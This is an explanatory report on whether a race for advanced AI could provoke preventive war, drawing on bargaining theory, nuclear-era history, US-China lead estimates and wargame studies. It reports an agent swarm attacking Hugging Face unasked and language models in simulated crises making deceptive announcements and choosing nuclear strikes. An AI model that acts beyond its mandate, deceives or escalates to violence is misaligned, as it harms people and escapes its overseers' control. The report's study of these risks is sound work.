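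Some concessions make the other side stronger and lead to further demands. Powell's examples are the disputes over Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and over the Golan Heights in 1967. A leader that offered advanced chips in exchange for peace could face the same problem, since the follower might use them to build its own system.

### What the follower has to believe

In the example, the follower knows that the leader's system will work, but a real government would have to guess. Suppose neither side knows whether the system will make any military difference. If it makes none, the two states stay evenly matched, and the follower can hope for up to 0.6 of the prize in every later year. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.

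If q is the probability of the decisive shift, waiting is worth up to 2.8q + 6.4(1 − q). This falls below 4.0, the value of fighting, when q is greater than two thirds. A follower that thinks the shift is only slightly more likely than not will therefore hold back.

This calculation uses the follower's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough, not the leader's real capability. A follower that is 80 percent sure of a breakthrough will attack even if the project would have failed, while one that puts the chance at 40 percent will let a decisive project finish.

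The threshold of two thirds assumes that the leader offers everything it credibly can. If the two sides would split the savings from peace evenly in later years, the follower would attack once it put the project's chance of success above about 42 percent. A leader that offers less is therefore in more danger. The danger is also greater if the project could bring a complete decisive strategic advantage, raising the leader's chance of victory to 1. In that case, even the most generous offer would fail once the follower put the project's chance of success above 53 percent.

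Higher expected losses from war have the opposite effect. If each side expected to lose more than about 0.16 a year instead of 0.1, the follower would not attack even if it were certain the leader's chance would rise to 0.9.

### How likely is an attack on the leader?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines how far AGI would create the conditions for a preventive attack. In its framework, such an attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that would expose it to a hostile rival, and thinks force would solve the problem with acceptable consequences.

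Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes an account of the most dangerous combination of beliefs. In this combination, leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, expect change to be rapid, and think the first state to develop and adopt AGI will keep its advantage.

These beliefs closely match the assumptions of the worked example. A decisive advantage is a rise to 0.9 instead of 0.6, rapid change is a rise in one year instead of four, and a lasting advantage is one that never falls back. The danger is greatest when leaders hold all these beliefs at once, which is one reason to expect attacks to be rare.

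After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Even a low probability of war between nuclear powers could be worth a great deal of effort to reduce.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect much more hostility. They think rivals will use preventive sabotage against any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, and they base their proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on that expectation. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. In his essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller defines preventive attack to include missile strikes, cyberattacks, assassinations and sabotage too subtle for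 the victim to trace. A follower could ruin a rival's training run without using military force, so sabotage may be likely even if war is not.

Sabotage also looks easy. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM, points out that the most advanced AI development needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and that most laboratories have poor security. Mueller adds that a state losing the race might not fear retaliation against its own AI industry, since it would lose less than the leader. But he notes that an attack small enough to hide may achieve little. If it only delayed the leader's project, the follower would face the same choice again when the project next neared completion.

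In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's theory of war to superintelligence and ends up more worried. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images, but they can't see which algorithms it runs. Judging the algorithms will get harder once developers keep their best models to themselves for longer, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger. Spies inside the leading project could reduce the uncertainty.

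Commitment problems worry Delaney more. Delaney thinks a country that alone develops superintelligence is more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it break a treaty without being punished. Delaney therefore sees a strong self-interested case for attacking before a rival succeeds, even though other countries might welcome the superintelligence if they were sure of sharing the wealth it created.

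Delaney's estimate, though it seems close to the 53 percent at which the follower attacks in the example, applies only after a country has developed superintelligence alone. A government deciding whether to attack would also have to estimate the chance that its rival would reach that point. If it put both probabilities at 60 percent, the overall chance of a decisive advantage would be 36 percent. In the example, that is too low for an attack unless the leader drives a hard bargain.

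Two readers who replied to Delaney dispute the estimate or its importance. One puts the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent, because even superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear forces reliably. The other expects superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product whose military uses spread gradually, as they did with computers. If governments see it that way, they will not notice a sudden shift in power. IAPS likewise treats the idea that China expects to lose nearly all its power as a premise that needs defending.

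Fearon's essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues challenges the case for attack more directly. He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. An intense crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A state could become far stronger through AGI and still lose the auction to one that cared more about the outcome.

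AGI could still help an attacker take less vital territory, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon expects a delay even then, because factories have to build new weapons and armies have to learn to use them. In terms of the example, he thinks the shift between nuclear powers would be small and war would cost far more than 0.1 a year. Either would keep a follower that agreed with him from attacking.

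A follower might not agree. Mueller writes that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide weapons that nobody can defend against, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. He notes that companies and individuals have strong incentives to encourage these expectations, which attract investment. An American company's sales pitch could therefore make a foreign government think a decisive shift is more likely.

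Mueller also doubts that China would necessarily want to stop an American project. Its leaders might be content to let American companies go first, then steal or copy the results and make better use of them. Sabotage would destroy what they hoped to exploit. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company, and so not take the threat seriously enough to sabotage the project.

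Like Burdette and Demelash, Mueller thinks major war is unlikely. Leaders are usually reluctant to take large risks knowingly, and the costs of a war between great powers are obvious. Mueller's agreement is not fully independent support, because he and Burdette co-wrote a 2025 article arguing that AI probably won't cause the next big war.

### Would the leader attack to stay first?

A leader may have a stronger motive to attack than its follower. Burdette and Demelash find that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The worked example suggests a reason. If the leader already has its AI system and a 0.9 chance of victory, but the follower will finish a similar system next year that makes the two sides even again, then the leader is now the side in decline.

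Fighting at once is worth (0.9 − 0.1) × 10 = 8.0 to the leader. If the leader waits, it can get at most the whole prize this year and 0.6 of it in each later year, for a total of 6.4. Attacking gains it at least 1.6. In the earlier example, where the same shift ran in the opposite direction, the follower gained only 1.2.

The difference comes from the year before the shift. A follower with an even chance of victory could expect only 0.4 a year from war, so it gains a lot from being offered the whole prize for that year. The same offer adds little for the leader, which could already expect 0.8 a year from war. The leader also needs less certainty to attack, because its threshold is about a 56 percent chance that the follower will catch up, compared with a threshold of two thirds for the follower in the earlier example.

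A leader with a working system would also know better than a follower what AGI could do, so it would have less doubt about what its rival was about to gain. Clark concludes from the paper that a state is more likely to attack if it is ahead and believes the technology is immensely powerful.

A leader that expects to stay ahead without effort has no need to attack. An attack is more likely if the leader believes that being the only one with AGI would be valuable for a long time, but that its rival will soon build AGI too. A government could easily believe this if its companies were only a few months ahead.

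Powell describes another motive for war, which applies even if the follower never catches up. Keeping a rival in check costs money every year, and a state may prefer one war to paying forever. If the leader could keep 0.9 of the prize each year in peace but had to spend 0.15 on forces to protect its position, peace would be worth 0.75 a year, less than the 0.8 it could expect from war.

Nuclear weapons restrain the leader as well. If each side lost more than about 0.18 a year from a war, the leader in the example would rather let its rival catch up than fight. A leader that could use its AI to pull further ahead would also have an alternative to war.

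### Before, during and after a monopoly

The two motives arise at different times. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, considers four phases of competition between the United States and China. First both pursue AGI, then one is about to achieve it, then only one has it, and finally both have it.

The follower's motive to attack is strongest just before its rival gets AGI. In the worked example, the follower's chance of winning a war stays the same until the rival's system is ready, so it loses nothing by waiting until the last year, as long as it receives at least 0.4 a year while it waits. The leader's motive to protect its monopoly begins once it has AGI and grows as the follower gets close to having it too. Once both have AGI, a further shift in power could still cause a war, but neither side has a monopoly to defend or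 prevent.

Stokes warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A follower could then miss its last chance to attack, or attack years too early because it thought that chance had come. He also stresses that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant. A state would have to find valuable tasks the system could do at a reasonable cost, which could sometimes be unworkable. A rival that understood this would have less reason to treat the first AGI as an emergency.

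The report recommends, among other things, that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Press accounts made this sound like a call for military action. The blogger ludditus reproduces a South China Morning Post story in *Quick Luddite Notes* headlined "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". According to the story, Stokes said at an online event that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include strikes on Chinese data centres.

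An AI-generated OECD entry in a database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, went further and attributed the proposal for strikes to the report itself. The report's recommendations do not include a strike. The report does advise the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI technology if China gets it first, so the press accounts were right about espionage, and it also recommends diplomatic channels with China. In other reported remarks, Stokes cautioned that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries.

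A rehearsal does not commit a government to act, and it might persuade officials that an attack would fail. But a Chinese official who read only the headline could conclude that the United States was planning to attack any project that came close to success. That would give China a reason to hide or hurry its project, and either response would make it harder for the United States to judge how close China was to succeeding.

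### Is the long wait for AGI the dangerous part?

In her essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years but thinks systems with some of its abilities may appear sooner. Governments could therefore spend many years unsure what their rivals can do or intend to do.

Her argument builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. If those states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst, arm themselves and may eventually launch a preventive attack.

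Kreps thinks AI makes this problem worse. Governments can count missiles, but progress in AI lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders struggle to assess. Companies' timetables may also differ from those of their governments, so a company's misstep could escalate a crisis that no government had planned.

Kreps therefore favours reaching AGI quickly while letting rivals watch. Governments would see enough test results and information about computing power to follow each other's progress, but companies would keep their designs secret. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate crises, for example to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade. She admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage if it revealed its progress while its rival hid its own, and that AGI could mislead governments that trusted it too much.

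Openness would help if a follower overestimated the leader's project. In the worked example, a follower that was 80 percent sure of a decisive shift would call off its attack if it learned that the true chance was 40 percent. But a follower that put the chance at 50 percent would attack if it learned that success was certain. Delaney also cautions that transparency might make a country more worried about its rival. In another essay in the volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect uncertainty about the size and duration of any lead to discourage drastic action.

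It is harder to argue that moving quickly makes an attack less likely. In Powell's model, the same shift in power causes a war if it takes one year but not if it takes four. Fearon also considers it plausible that a faster arrival of advanced AI would be more destabilising, because governments might panic. A very fast transition could be over before the follower had time to react, but a follower that expected this would have a reason to act sooner.

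Kreps's concern also depends on a long wait, which Miles Brundage does not expect. In the same volume, he predicts that by the end of 2027, barring major efforts to prevent it, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s, and he expects economies and armed forces to take more than a few years after that to adopt it widely. If Mueller is right about adoption, military power would shift gradually even if the technical breakthrough were sudden. A follower that mistook the breakthrough for the shift in power might attack while there was still time to negotiate.

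## What have states and AI companies done when they thought they were ahead, behind or alone?

Governments have already faced some of these choices with nuclear weapons. In the four best-documented cases, the American government had to decide. It later declassified many of the papers, which is why the cases are so well documented, but historians still have to infer officials' motives from memoranda and memoirs. Four cases from one country can show that a belief does not always lead to the expected action, but not how often it does.

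### The fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, believed Germany had a head start.

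By 1942 this was wrong. The German army had given up its leading role in the research because it did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. That June, the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave the armaments minister, Albert Speer, no reason to expect one soon, and the work continued on a small scale. German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, while the American project grew to employ more than 100,000 people.

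The Americans tried several ways of making bomb material at once and started building factories before anyone had shown that the methods worked at scale, which mostly risked money. They also considered a far greater danger, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, said in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, because even a Nazi victory would have been better. But he said this many years later, and he never faced that choice because calculations had soon suggested that the danger was negligible.

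In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the laboratory at Los Alamos the next month, after learning that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, but almost nobody else did. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff never worked harder to speed up the bomb than after Germany surrendered. They tested it ten weeks after the surrender.

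By then the United States had other reasons to continue. It was still fighting Japan, and it had spent heavily on the project. Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, say as early as March 1944 that its main purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The fear of being second had helped to start the project, but work continued after that fear had gone. Nobody can know whether the discovery would have mattered more in 1942, before the factories existed.

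### The missile gap

The American reaction to Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles is a clearer case of a country that wrongly thought it was falling behind. In December 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 operational intercontinental missiles about a year after fielding its first ten, and 500 within two or three years.

The estimates fell as evidence accumulated, but at different speeds. In June 1961 the main estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, while air force intelligence estimated about 120 and army and navy intelligence thought there were only a few. The air force's budget would have gained most from a large missile programme, which may have influenced its view, although the army and navy also had a motive to play down the threat. By September, photographs from the first spy satellites had reduced the main estimate to between 10 and 25,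 still well above the true number of four.

President Eisenhower doubted that a missile gap existed, partly because of spy-plane photographs, but he kept the evidence secret. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The United States kept building up its missile force after discovering that there was no gap, partly because the armed forces, Congress and manufacturers had all come to expect a large force.

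The discovery also made a first strike look feasible, because the United States now knew that Soviet nuclear forces were small enough to be plausible targets. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a limited strike on those forces. Kennedy asked his commanders about such an attack but did not order one. The next month his administration announced that the United States was far ahead. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, and many historians think he also wanted a quick way to reduce the American advantage. If they are right, a follower took a desperate risk after the leader had advertised its lead.

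### The American monopoly

American officials disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years, while the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

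Several prominent people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the capacity of any country outside its firm alliances to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. Calls for preventive war continued after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department repudiated his speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

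President Truman rejected preventive war for both moral and practical reasons. He told Americans in September 1950 that it was a weapon of dictators. The United States also had few atomic bombs, with nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that even a successful atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. NSC 68, the government's main strategy paper of 1950, repeated both the moral and the military objections.

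Fearon's theory would not predict a war in these circumstances. The monopoly gave the United States nothing close to a decisive strategic advantage, and a war would have brought heavy losses. Most officials also expected the monopoly to last for years, so they saw less need to hurry, and they learned of its end only afterward. Truman then chose to get further ahead instead of attacking, and in January 1950 he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The case is therefore encouraging evidence about how a leading state behaves when its weapon can't guarantee victory. It provides little evidence about how a state would behave if it expected to win with few losses and knew that its rival would catch up the next year.

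### Whether to strike China's nuclear programme

By 1963 the United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads, while China was still working on its first. Kennedy feared what a nuclear China might do. That spring the Joint Chiefs of Staff described options ranging from sabotage and blockade to an attack with tactical nuclear weapons. In July Kennedy instructed Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

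Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, helped change the argument with studies he wrote in 1963 and 1964. He concluded that a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power in Asia little. China would use them mainly for deterrence and political influence, since any attack on American forces would invite devastating retaliation. He also thought an American strike on China's nuclear facilities would damage the United States politically and might miss facilities that intelligence agencies had not found.

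In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack without provocation. They were still willing to consider joint action with the Soviet Union, and to look closely at bombing the nuclear sites if they were already fighting China for some other reason.

In late August the CIA's analysts judged that China would probably not test its bomb before the end of the year, because they did not realise that it was already producing enriched uranium. China tested the bomb on October 16. A government that planned to strike at the last moment could have missed its chance.

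In this decision, a state with a very strong lead let a hostile rival acquire the same kind of weapon, after its officials had seriously studied how to prevent it. The main reason seems to be that they came to believe the rival's first bombs would change little. It would be harder to believe this about a rival's first AGI if that system could help build much better ones. The decision may also have depended on who was president, since Kennedy had been more alarmed about China's programme than Johnson was.

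### How far ahead are American AI companies?

Since 2025 the argument over leads has moved to AI, where most estimates put China's best models about half a year behind America's. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, put it at "at least several months" in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. Graylin's estimate is lower, at two to three months.

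Such figures describe models that outsiders can test, so they reveal little about systems that laboratories keep private. The gap also depends on what the follower can learn from the leader. Chinese laboratories train their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. They can also adopt efficient methods that American companies have already proved, and use smuggled chips or stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

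American officials describe the gap between American and Chinese AI differently. In clips played on the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States must not lose the AI arms race. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, recounts hearing people in Washington say they would be more comfortable slowing down if the US lead were larger, though none of them could say how large it would have to be. Tests have shown Chinese models behind for the past year, but Americans keep describing China as catching up or even winning.

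Qian attributes this largely to anxiety, which makes people mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for usable capabilities. The missile gap had a similar effect on American politics. But the reassuring photographs were secret in 1960, and anyone can now look up the test results. Publishing better measurements may therefore do less to calm a race than one would expect from the history of the missile gap.

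### Anthropic's promise to wait if it has a lead

Anthropic's own safety rules now depend partly on whether it believes it is ahead. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this with a promise to delay development and deployment if Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. As a working test, a model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

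Anthropic's reason is that a developer pausing alone may make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who pushed for the change, adds that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause.

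Like the leader in the race models, Anthropic promises caution only while its lead is wide, so the promise lapses when the race is closest and most dangerous. Anthropic does not define a significant lead and judges for itself whether it has one. Because this promise requires clear evidence of a lead, it does not oblige Anthropic to wait when it is unsure of its position.

The promise requires a lead over every competitor, including American ones. A six-month lead over China would not trigger it if OpenAI were about to build a comparable model. Anthropic also promises to delay its own model if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. That delay would last until Anthropic matches their standard. If competitors are close behind and careless, neither promise requires a delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*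 (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### The call to slow down in September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on September 12, 2026, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

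He proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Second, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second would partly solve the problem with the company's own policy, because American competitors that slowed down together could use their shared lead over China as time for safety work.

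Amodei would limit any slowdown to the length of the American lead. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow by more than this. He also hopes that slowing down would buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. At current estimates, the lead would cover only about six and a half months of that if China kept its present pace, so his plan needs a wider lead or slower Chinese progress. In May, Anthropic had argued that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as much time as Amodei wants.

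ChinaTalk thinks the lead would last longer than this arithmetic implies, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy if American companies slowed. If following American work saves them six months, and American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow the growth of capabilities inside the American companies, which holding back finished models does not do. Under such limits, ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead, though probably not all of it. The estimate depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following American work, which is hard to measure from outside.

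The heads of rival companies largely welcomed the proposal. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also accept independent evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the proposal but thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. The blogger Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it.

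President Trump refused the next day. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). He also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026). European governments ruled out halting AI. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook for holding China back (Exame, *A 'guerra fria da IA'*, 2026).

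### One lead, opposite conclusions

Trump and Amodei agree that the United States is ahead and should stay ahead, but they draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Amodei fears that the systems may escape control, while Trump and his allies dismiss such concerns as overblown or self-serving, as Garekar explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the danger of the technology also determines whether a leader pauses.

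People who give similar estimates of the American lead draw different conclusions from it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". ChinaTalk gives nearly the same estimate but concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for an agreement with China. Some of this disagreement is about how much safety measures would slow the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates have asked for would change the race by perhaps one or two percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. A long pause would have a much larger effect.

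Companies have also used the fear of falling behind to argue for speed. This argument can be made whether a country is ahead or behind, so it can't depend much on the country's actual position. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors overtake American ones. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down.

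The American government doesn't do everything it could to protect its lead either. Amodei wants the US to stop selling advanced AI chips to China, but Trump has been open to selling it Nvidia's H200, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. China can retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American weapons manufacturers need, so the government has to weigh its lead in AI against other interests.

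The companies' motives are harder to establish than those of Cold War officials, because most of the evidence is statements written for the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe might call for a slowdown while it was ahead, but so might one that wanted to protect its position. In a sequel dated November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safe practices, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He now proposes legislation that would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors and would include speed limits on AI systems that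 improve themselves.

China has less reason to welcome a slowdown that depends on keeping it behind. Amodei wants democracies to have as large a lead as possible so that they have time to be careful. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) objects that an overwhelming American lead could convince Beijing that it was running out of time to act, and that it might move against Taiwan or American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

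## How do people and language models behave in simulated races and crises?

Historians cannot separate the effect of a government's beliefs about its position from the effects of everything else happening at the time. Experimenters can set the rules of a contest, repeat it and change one condition at a time, but the contests are less realistic because players risk little or nothing by misjudging a rival.

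### People who can strike first

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost everything earned so far, earned much less afterwards and could no longer strike back. A player might do this out of spite, or for protection against a spiteful opponent. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions to separate these motives and measure the effect of trust. They found that players did not act out of pure spite but strongly feared that others would. Mutual trust could reduce the hostility considerably. Because the four versions differ in the scope for spite, fear and trust, they cannot show how a lead would affect that fear.

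In the pre-emptive strike game in *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013), neither player gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. The attacker loses a little and the victim loses much more, so both do best if neither attacks. But if, for example, an attacker loses 1, the victim loses 10 and the attack stops the victim from striking, a player who sees more than a 10 percent chance that the other would otherwise attack does better by striking first. This threshold is far below the 50 percent in Schelling's example because the attacker loses so little compared with the loss an attack can prevent.

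A significant proportion of participants attacked. Simunovic and colleagues had also sorted people into groups on trivial grounds, but it made no difference whether the opponent came from the same group. A follow-up with 176 participants, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), confirmed that fear led to attacks and spite did not. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on this research, Simunovic stresses that people paid to protect what they had even though staying passive would have left them better off. This is a simple form of the Hobbesian trap. But the players have nothing to race for, so the game cannot show how fear compares with the wish to protect a lead or to catch up.

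Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested the other main motive for attack, the expectation of decline. Their game has two stages. In each, a rising power proposes how to divide a prize, and a declining power accepts or fights. The rising power's chance of winning a fight goes up between the stages. As Powell's theory predicts, players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller, and when the rising power could commit to a later offer. High costs of fighting could almost eliminate these wars, depending on the rising power's first offer.

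Communication and repeated play also made preventive war less likely. Repetition probably helps less when the loser may not survive to play again. The game's rules also fix the shift in power, so the declining player doesn't have to guess whether the rival's project will succeed. In the worked example of preventive war, whether the follower attacked depended on that guess.

### Experts who play governments

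Role-playing games lack most of this control but allow richer decisions. Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018, lets participants explore how AI might develop and is also meant to make them aware of catastrophic risks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) bases its lessons on structured questions answered by the game's three senior facilitators. Facilitators who have watched many players can notice moves that a laboratory game would not have allowed. But three people's judgements of a game designed partly to warn its players cannot establish whether those players raced because they thought they were ahead, because they thought they were behind, or because the scenario encouraged it.

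*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played the most senior officials of the US National Security Council, who had to work out what the attack meant for the country and recommend a response. The adversary was rogue AI rather than a rival state, so the exercise is closer to the problem of an unobserved third party than to a race. Because all the participants advised the same government, it cannot show how a competitor would have reacted to their advice.

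### Language models in command

Researchers can put language models through far more simulated crises than people have time for. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of invented nations, and most of the models escalated, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear war, and the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Jensen and colleagues also cite Lamparth and colleagues, who found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. Neither result shows how newer models behave.

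Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games totalling 329 turns. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played each of the others six times and a copy of themselves once. In each game, the models lead two nuclear powers, one with the larger arsenal and the other with the larger army. Each turn, both simultaneously choose from 30 actions that range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. They also announce what they intend to do, and the announcement may be false. The side that took the more violent action gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game at once.

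Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines between 12 and 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline would win. The table shows each model's record against the others, excluding wins against copies of itself, and how violent its actions were on average. On Payne's scale, all-out conventional war scores 100, limited nuclear use 450 and strategic nuclear war 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores.

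| | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour much under deadlines. Claude's results got much worse mainly because it lost all three games with deadlines to GPT-5.2, which it had beaten in all three games without deadlines.

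### Behind, ahead and out of time

Falling behind alone did not make GPT-5.2 take large risks. In the games without deadlines, when it knew it was losing and chose to escalate, its actions averaged 318, compared with 411 to 415 for the other two models. It often noted that its position was getting worse and held back anyway. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game. In the last turn of a contest for mineral rights, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won with a limited nuclear strike. A follower in the preventive war model likewise waits until its last chance to act.

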